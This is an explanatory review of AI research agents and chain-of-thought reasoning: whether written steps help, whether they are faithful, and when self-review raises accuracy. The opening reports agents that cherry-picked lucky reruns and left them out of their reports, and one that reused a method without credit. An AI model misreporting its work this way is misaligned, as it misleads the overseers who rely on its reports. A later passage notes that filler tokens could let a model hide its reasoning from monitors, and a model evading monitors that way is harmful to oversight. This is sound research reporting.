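Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which differ slightly by chance, and benefited from the luckiest results. The best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true level. The agents' working shows that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in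 passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports also overstated the originality of their methods.

SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success, and most human attempts at a new method presumably fail too. A score of 15% therefore doesn't show that an average researcher would have done better with the same resources. The misleading reports are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to delegate research, because a person has to recheck all the work.

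Two newer models had probably encountered the SDPO paper in training, so their runs tested whether they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra achieved the study's highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's result, and neither did Fable 5 when given the paper's text, so a lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty.

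### Two research questions graded by their authors

Agents in the Epoch AI test still had a specified score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the broader task of writing papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with a budget of $3,000 for calls to the model and additional money for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

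They rejected both, giving the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. Of the eleven study collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

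The agents' judgement was much worse. Each began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data and dropped it within ten hours. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Because a few signals had failed, the paper on tables of data concluded that no useful signal existed inside the model. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

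An AI reviewer had pointed out the same flaw. Each agent could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although the criticism called for new data or a different approach. It is unclear how well the reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right both times.

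The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that both could have biased the grades. The harness the agents ran in, OpenClaw, may also have held them back. To check this, the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. This contrasts with Epoch AI's test, where having a single score to beat may have encouraged agents to exploit chance variation.

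### Newer models on research work

The models in Kirgis and colleagues' study are no longer the strongest, and the later evidence is more mixed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects and graphic design. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65% of the available points. Eight months earlier, AI had failed every task in a smaller trial by one of the organisation's researchers. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

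Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a November test in which agents had to develop their own experiments and measures of success for 25 machine-learning problems. The agents had 12 hours and access to powerful GPUs, but all five models fell short of the target.

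## Asking a model to show its steps

Before reasoning models, users had to ask for a chain of thought. In 2022, adding a few lines to the prompt could triple or quadruple a model's score on school arithmetic. Later work has explained part of the effect and identified its limits.

### Why written steps can help

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network built as a stack of layers. To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through each layer once. A layer can combine information from many parts of the text at once, but it can use only what earlier layers have computed. The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a hard question gets no more rounds of computation per token than an easy one.

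A model might be asked to start with 7, multiply by 8, subtract 19, multiply by 6 and add 45. If it answers immediately, it has to calculate 56, 37, 222 and 267 in turn inside the stack before any of the answer appears. A model that shows its steps first writes "7 × 8 = 56". The 56 is now part of the text, so the first layer can read it on the next run, and the model only has to work out 56 − 19 = 37. It then works out 37 × 6 = 222, and finally 222 + 45 = 267. A large model may well manage four operations without writing anything down. With four hundred, it would run out of layers unless it found a shortcut, but it could keep going if it wrote out the steps.

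Some long calculations have shortcuts. A model can add eight numbers in three rounds instead of seven by adding them in pairs, adding those sums in pairs, and then adding the last two sums. Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut. For example, most complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of parallel rounds is enough to work out the final order of five shuffled cups for every length of shuffle.

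Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it may write for an input of length n. With no steps, it can't solve all cup-shuffling problems, or always tell whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another. Letting the number of steps grow like the logarithm of n helps little. If the number is proportional to n, the transformer can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states, such as one that tracks the 120 possible orders of five cups. If the number grows like a power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that T written steps are enough to carry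 out any circuit of T logic gates.

Some of the limits on transformers that don't write steps depend on standard but unproved conjectures. Still, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, treats it as known that writing steps makes transformers strictly more powerful. These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may not find that setting. They also don't show whether the steps written in a particular answer produced it. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on shuffling and two other tasks that appear to need many steps in sequence. The transformers needed only a few layers when they wrote steps, but failed or needed a great many layers when they didn't.

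### Worked examples and "Let's think step by step"

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put solved problems into the prompt before the question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. One version of the solution gave only the answer, 11, while another also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the version with only the answer, and 9, which is correct, after the version with the steps.

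Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) report in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of GSM8k problems with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones. PaLM 540B is a Google model with 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit from worked examples at the time, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. Better training has since removed that threshold, and models with 32 billion parameters now solve competition problems by writing long chains of steps.

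Two control experiments by Wei and colleagues help to explain the gain. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer instead of steps. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than prompting with ordinary examples. The dots gave the model extra computation but no intermediate results to use, so their failure to help much fits the idea that the gain comes from the content of the steps.

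Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and began the answer with "Let's think step by step". After the model had written its working, they prompted it again for the final answer. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems called MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy was higher with eight worked examples instead, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

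Part of the apparent gain on other tasks came from the way the prompt asked for the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, the score rose from 12.7% without steps to 54.8% with them. But when Kojima and colleagues ended both prompts with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The gain on MultiArith was almost as large after the same change.

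Asking for steps also lowered the score on one set of commonsense questions, from 68.8% to 64.6%. In one question, the model had to choose where a well-used toy car is likely to be. It reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house, so it chose "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which it had chosen when it answered directly. The reasoning is sound, so the lower score partly reflects how the test was designed.

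### The search for a better phrase

The wording of the prompt affected these early models' accuracy a good deal. On MultiArith, they scored 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", which was about the same as with no phrase.

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues automated the search for good phrases. They gave a language model a list of earlier phrases, the accuracy each had achieved and a few sample problems, and asked it for a better phrase. They scored its suggestions on a small set of training problems, added them to the list and repeated the process. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8k test for two Google models.

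| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way …" | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Best phrase found by the search | 80.2 | 68.5 |

The highest-scoring phrase for PaLM 2-L was the now-famous "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The mention of breathing probably contributed little, since "Break this down." scored 79.9%, only about four fewer correct answers out of 1,319 problems. A phrase's meaning was also a poor guide to its effect. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, over 20 points below "Let's think step by step."

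The way Yang and colleagues used PaLM 2-L helps explain its sensitivity to wording. This version had not been trained to follow instructions, and the phrase formed the opening words of its answer. The model was therefore continuing a text, and different openings lead to different kinds of text. The choice of phrase made much less difference to text-bison, which had been trained to follow instructions. PaLM 2-L's best phrase also beat "Let's think step by step" by more than nine points on two other sets of mathematics problems, though still on the same model.

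### Where the gains lie

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between answering directly and writing steps first. Writing steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them. Writing steps also takes more computing, so a fairer comparison would let the model use the same amount to produce several direct answers and combine them.

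Their own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This roughly fits the theory, since algebra consists of many small operations that depend on one another, whereas a question about where on a river you could fill an upright cup (under a waterfall) mostly requires one piece of knowledge.

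Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Writing out steps helped mainly with carrying it out, and a model that wrote the plan and handed it to a separate solving program did better than one that did both itself. Asking for code may therefore be better than asking for steps when a program can do the calculation.

Scoring can distort such comparisons. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vats, Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o 28,000 school-level problems. It solved 28.8% when asked for only the final answer and 39.0% when asked for steps. Accuracy rose by 33.1 points in algebra but fell by 32.5 in comparing and sorting numbers.

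A fault in the automatic grading seems more likely to explain the low scores on tasks of the second kind than Vats and colleagues' suggestion that step-by-step reasoning interferes with them. With steps, GPT-4o scored exactly zero on several topics, including whether a number is prime, where guessing would get about half the questions right. In a smaller experiment by the same team, its score on one kind of sorting problem rose from 28% to 76% when it was allowed to reason briefly.

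### Tasks on which steps lower accuracy

Clearer evidence of harm comes from tasks on which people also do worse when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six such tasks from psychology and found that asking models to show their steps clearly hurt performance on three of them.

In one task, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 examples and judges whether a new string follows the same rules. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote steps. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares GPT-4o answering directly with o1-preview, whose reasoning Liu and colleagues could not turn off, so it mixes the effect of steps with the difference between the two models.

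The second task was to recognise a face among similar ones. All six models scored lower when asked to show their steps, and GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Small differences between two faces with the same hair and eye colour are hard to describe in words.

The third task shows most clearly how steps can mislead. The model had to learn the labels of ten vehicles over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o learned all ten labels in an average of 2.9 rounds when it answered directly. When it wrote out steps, it needed an average of 12.5 and often had not succeeded by the limit of 15. It typically got stuck at eight out of ten, the score it would get by applying the general rule based on that one feature. Prompting the model to match licence plates removed the disadvantage.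 Each step a model writes becomes input for everything that follows, whether the step is a correct intermediate result or a bad hypothesis.

The effects on the other three tasks were mixed. In one, the model had to judge whether two statements contradict each other. On one set of such pairs, showing steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. Liu and colleagues looked for tasks where showing steps would reduce accuracy, so their results don't show how common such tasks are in ordinary use.

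### Models that write steps unasked

Reasoning models already think step by step, so telling them to do so should now improve accuracy much less than it did in 2022, when the large gains came from getting models to write working they would otherwise have skipped. It can even be hard to stop a reasoning model from writing out its reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which models kept reasoning after being told to answer directly or being given the correct answer in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning about sentences with no difficult grammar.

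More recent tests therefore tend to vary how much a model reasons. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intentions, where a model's first reading was often too literal. It lowered accuracy on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where further reasoning sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions about what other people believe or intend. Models did best with a moderate amount of reasoning, and capping its length reduced failures. Some models also worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them, and they did better when made to reason first and look for a matching option afterwards.

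### Shorter chains and harder questions

Wrong answers tend to come with longer chains of thought. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones. This figure can mislead because harder questions lead to both longer chains and more wrong answers. Suppose a model always writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions, which it gets right, and 20,000 on hard ones, which it gets wrong. Its wrong responses will be ten times as long as its right ones, even if shortening them would not correct any.

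Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then separately scored the answer with the shortest reasoning chain, the one with the longest, and one chosen at random. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

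| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

Every model did much worse with its longest chains. The advantage of the shortest chains over random ones was smaller and less consistent. On one competition, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest chains and 72.3% with random ones. Hassid and colleagues also confirmed that harder questions need longer chains, so a short chain is a good sign only when compared with other attempts at the same question.

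Even then, length may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. A model that has made a mistake may keep backtracking, and stopping it early would not correct the mistake. Some evidence suggests that length itself matters, since each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy first rose and then fell as reasoning chains grew, and the best length was shorter for more capable models. Hassid and colleagues also trained two models on short, long or randomly chosen chains. Training on short chains improved accuracy, while training on long ones made the models slower without a significant gain.

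The same team used the pattern to choose answers. Their method starts several attempts at once, stops the rest when three have finished reasoning, and takes a majority vote among those three. It beat an ordinary majority vote with the same amount of computing and took up to a third less time. The method doesn't instruct the model to shorten its reasoning, so it is not evidence that telling a model to be brief would improve its answers.

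## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A chain of thought can raise accuracy without showing how the model reached its answer. The model may reach its answer early and write the working afterwards, or the extra tokens may allow more computation while their content hardly matters. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. They test this by labeling each step by what it appears to do, changing or deleting steps to check whether the answer changes, or reading the model's internal activity as it writes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, so most of the evidence comes from open models, some of them very small.

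### What checks in a chain accomplish

Asked what 1 + 1 equals "in math", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it should double-check for a trick, then considered binary arithmetic and Boolean algebra. NYU Shanghai's *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* gives this as an example of a common habit. For *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the habit by collecting solutions to mathematics problems from four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and having GPT-5 label every step. Steps in which a model questioned or commented on its own reasoning often made up at least a third of the total. They were most common on MATH500, although its problems are easier than those of the AIME competition.

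Some of these steps were rethinks, in which the model changed its strategy, and others were rechecks of a result it already had. About 85% to 95% of rechecks, depending on the set of problems, confirmed the earlier work.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what models do after first stating an answer. They tested eight open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the later checks ended with the same answer, right or wrong, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

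Checking can improve accuracy even if it rarely corrects anything. Suppose a solution depends on 20 intermediate results, each independently right 98% of the time. All 20 will be right in about 67% of solutions. If the model rechecks every result, corrects half of the errors and introduces no new ones, each result will be right 99% of the time, and all 20 will be right in about 82% of solutions. Only one recheck in a hundred will have corrected anything, even though the model corrects half of the errors, because 98% of the results were already right.

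Stopping a model from checking its work is a more informative test. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, Long and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. (A weaker phrase, "No need to check", could trigger repeated attempts to check.) Across three models, solutions became 11% to 13% shorter on average, and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

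They then suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 had been unnecessary. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. Most rechecks therefore seem unnecessary, but the few that find errors are worth keeping. About 30% of the rechecks in the collection had been necessary, compared with 5% to 15% in the earlier count, so the share evidently varies with the problems and with how researchers select the rechecks.

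Training on text that contains many checks can also improve a model. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on different sets of correct solutions. The solutions in each set stopped after stating the answer a fixed number of times, from one to six, and every set contained the same total amount of text. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from more accurate first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suspect that repeated checks show the model several routes to the same answer.

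### Changing and deleting steps

Labels describe what a step appears to do, but they can't show whether the model used it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step, cut the chain off after that step and added "The final result is", so that the model had to answer at once. They measured how much the change affected the probability of the model's original answer. Because intact earlier steps can make a later one redundant, they also repeated the measurement with altered numbers in all the earlier steps. The score of a step is

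½(|a| + |b|),

where a is the change in probability with the earlier steps intact and b is the change with them altered. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 90.0% to 89.8% in the first case and from 31.0% to 30.4% in the second. The score is then ½(0.002 + 0.006), or 0.004. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

On MATH, a set of school competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps largely preserved its accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. After training on 300 chains shortened this way, a smaller Nemotron model still scored 88% on MATH and used a third fewer tokens.

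Some decorative steps were checks. In one example, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it processed the check corrected the answer in, at best, about 51% of such cases.

A step can get a low score even if the model used it. The model may recognise a wrong number in the step and carry on with the right one, as a careful reader does with a misprint, and would then seem to be ignoring the step. On an easy problem, the model may also give its answer a probability near 100% from the start, so that any step would change little. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and acknowledge that it can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer. The deletion experiment is stronger evidence because it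 removed many steps at once and accuracy largely held up.

A chain of thought can also leave out something that influenced the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who put hints in prompts and looked for cases in which reasoning models relied on them. In some settings the models mentioned the hint in less than 20% of those cases, although in others they mentioned it much more often.

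### Dots and irrelevant steps

In Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiment, replacing the written steps with a row of dots made little difference to accuracy. But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can learn to use dots. They trained a very small transformer, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether a list contains three entries whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 does, because the first digits of the last three entries add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2), and so do the second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

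With dots before the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy, while models trained to answer immediately failed on long lists. The model with dots could compute the sum of a different pair of entries at each dot, all in parallel, and then look for a third entry that completes one of those sums. Dots can't make up for missing steps on a task such as tracking shuffled cups, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

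The model learned to use dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the work into parallel parts. Ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from dots on standard tests. The experiment shows that a transformer can compute while producing meaningless text, but it gives no reason to think that the written steps of those two models worked this way.

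Kambhampati's laboratory tested steps that looked meaningful but belonged to a different problem. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Most training examples included the record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that first explores the cells with the smallest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A program can check every line of such a record. For some models, the researchers paired each maze with the record from a different maze.

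Models trained without search records solved 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained with correct records and 83.3% for models trained with swapped records. On a second type of maze, with loops and open chambers, the models trained with swapped records beat those trained with correct records by a much larger margin.

In this experiment, the researchers replaced correct traces with irrelevant ones in the training data, so the models learned from the start to write an irrelevant trace before the path. Quanta Magazine describes the change as replacing a model's correct traces, which could suggest that the researchers disrupted a working model's reasoning. The irrelevant text may have let the models do more computation, as dots do. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. When the model trained on correct traces solved a maze of a familiar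 type, its trace was fully valid 97.7% of the time.

The link weakened as the mazes became harder. In a separate test, only 51.8% of the correct paths through the hardest mazes came with a valid record. The checker rejects a record for a single mistake, even if the record is thousands of tokens long, so some of the invalid records may have been mostly right.

Further training that rewarded only correct paths, as the training of reasoning models often does, could also weaken the link. On the mazes with loops, it raised one model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record of steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. These models had not been trained on ordinary language, and a model that has learned arithmetic from human text may depend more on what its steps mean. However, Valmeekam and colleagues saw broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3 8B, an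 ordinary language model, on the same mazes.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can often decode part of the hidden state's content, even when the token is only a dot.

Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion), with prompts that included dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. Both models did better with these additions, although neither had received special training with dots, as Pfau's small transformer had. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

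To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model has to recall 74 and 6 and sum them to get 80. Brauer and colleagues looked for such values by taking the operation that normally turns the last hidden state into word probabilities and applying it to earlier layers. The first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

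The model also used what it stored at the dots. Brauer and colleagues copied the activity stored at 100 dots from one question into another that had the same number to add but a different fact to recall. The model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time.

DeepSeek also wrote out its steps for the systems of equations, and each intermediate value appeared in its hidden states just before the model wrote it down. On this task, at least, the written steps matched the order of the computation, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a reader being able to follow them. However, the task has unusually clear intermediate values, and worked examples in the prompt fixed the format of the steps.

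Brauer and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that a model struggles to hide its reasoning from a monitor when the task is too hard to solve without written steps. Meaningless text can let a model solve more tasks without such steps. In work by Greenblatt, which Brauer and colleagues also cite, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

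Hidden states also contain information about whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They labelled the intermediate answers in each reasoning chain right or wrong, then trained a probe (a small classifier) to predict the label from the hidden state at that point. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this information was present before the model had written the answer.

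Zhang and colleagues then stopped this model's reasoning as soon as the probe rated an intermediate answer at least 85% likely to be correct. The model used about 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when it reasoned to the end. But on logic puzzles, a probe trained on GSM8K ranked right answers above wrong ones only 56% of the time.

Chen Zhao, a member of the team, told NYU Shanghai that models have "a sense of when they're right" but don't use it on their own. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the probe may partly be detecting how difficult the problem is. Models are right more often on easy problems, so a probe that recognised easy problems would score well without detecting anything about the answer. The researchers also trained the probe on thousands of answers they had labelled. A model reviewing its own answer has no such labels, and the experiment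 doesn't show that telling it to double-check would make it use the same information.

### Retrieval, reasoning and the wrong reasons

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argued that language models perform "approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct a likely continuation from patterns in their training data rather than looking up stored text exactly, as a database would. If so, rewording a problem should lower their accuracy even when its logic stays the same. GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking problems, but its performance fell sharply when Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that causes no trouble for conventional planning programs.

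Kambhampati's group softened this view when OpenAI released o1. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) called o1 fundamentally different from earlier models and described a move towards "approximate reasoning", though it found the model's performance far from robust. In 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models fall between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares their written steps to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words barely matter as long as they bring back something useful.

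Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest treating the steps as text added to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can follow them. They accept that some steps may read as sound reasoning, but argue that this may be accidental and that users can't rely on it.

Bubeck takes nearly the opposite view. When Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's unit distance proof had depended on anything outside the chain of thought, such as Lean, he replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read the chain. But OpenAI had released only a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Outsiders therefore can't test the original chain by deleting a step or comparing it with the model's hidden states, and the proof's correctness doesn't show whether the written steps produced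 it.

Melanie Mitchell agrees that training models to write out reasoning improves their results. She worries that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, as when models used shortcuts to solve some of her visual puzzles.

These positions lead to different predictions. If a model reasons as a person would, changing a step that the conclusion depends on should either change the conclusion or lead the model to notice the error. Its skill should also carry over to unfamiliar problems. If it mostly retrieves what it saw in training, the content of the steps should matter less, and accuracy should fall as problems become less like the training data. If it relies on shortcuts, it should do well on a test but fail on variants where the shortcuts give wrong answers.

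The evidence about individual steps fits neither Bubeck's claim nor the strongest version of Kambhampati's. The many decorative steps and unmentioned hints are hard to reconcile with the idea that a chain is a full record of human-like reasoning. But deleting high-scoring steps did noticeably more harm than deleting low-scoring ones, which is unlikely if content barely matters.

Recent results on unfamiliar problems, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games and First Proof's heat equation, favour Bubeck's view. Kambhampati can reply that models combine pieces of many examples, and that software often checks the result. That reply is testable only if he specifies in advance how far a problem must be from the training data before this method fails, because otherwise almost any success would be compatible with retrieval.

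The results on altered problems support Mitchell's worry, including the cases where otherwise capable models claimed to prove false theorems. These results don't imply that a particular correct answer came from a shortcut, and for some purposes it hardly matters how a model reached its answer. Her example is AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful although nobody can say which statistical associations it relies on.

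Whether the written steps produced the answer matters more when users can't check the answer, and readable steps may then mislead them. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a model's answers that they couldn't check. Those who saw the model's written reasoning, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw only the answers.

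## The arithmetic of when a second look raises accuracy

A review can repair only wrong answers and damage only right ones, so its effect on accuracy depends on how many of each the model had at the start. Let A be the accuracy before the review, r the repair rate and h the damage rate. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − A of the total, and the review repairs (1 − A)r. Right answers make up a share A, and the review damages Ah. The new accuracy is

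A′ = A + (1 − A)r − Ah.

Accuracy rises only if (1 − A)r is larger than Ah, which is the same as

A < r/(r + h).

If two models each repair 20% of their wrong answers and damage 5% of their right ones, the break-even point for both is an initial accuracy of 0.20/0.25, or 80%. On 2,000 questions, a model with 50% accuracy starts with 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. It repairs 200 and damages 50, so its accuracy rises to 57.5%. A model with 95% accuracy starts with 1,900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. It repairs 20 and damages 95, so its accuracy falls to 91.25%. The second model loses accuracy because it has many more right answers to damage than wrong ones to repair.

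In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) states that a second look raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than A/(1 − A) times the damage rate, where A is the accuracy of the first answers. The multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) lowers accuracy even if the model repairs every error. The same instruction to double-check can therefore raise accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one.

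The formula gives a repair and a damaged answer equal weight. Zhang gives a more general version that weights each damaged answer by λ, which makes the break-even point r/(r + λh). If breaking one working program counts as much as three repairs, the break-even point in the example drops from 80% to about 57%.

Accuracy before and after a review is not enough to work out the rates at which the review repairs wrong answers and damages right ones. Reitich shows this with a published result in which GPT-4's score on 200 school arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. The model might have repaired none of its nine errors and damaged eight right answers, or repaired all nine and damaged seventeen.

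### Repeated reviews

If the rates stay constant, each further review moves accuracy closer to the break-even point, where repairs and damage cancel out. Writing L for r/(r + h), the accuracy after t reviews is

Aₜ = L + (1 − r − h)ᵗ(A₀ − L).

In the example, 1 − r − h is 0.75, so each review moves accuracy a quarter of the remaining way to 80%, whether it starts above or below that level.

| Reviews | Starting at 50% | Starting at 95% |
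|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 63.1 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 67.3 | 86.3 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 83.6 |
| 10 | 78.3 | 80.8 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula in different notation. Their "confidence level" is 1 − h and their "critique score" is r. They estimated both from a single review and used them to predict accuracy over five reviews. The predictions closely matched the results for the combinations of eight models and eight question sets that they tested. They also set the initial answers of Llama 3 8B so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right, and accuracy converged to the same value from every starting point.

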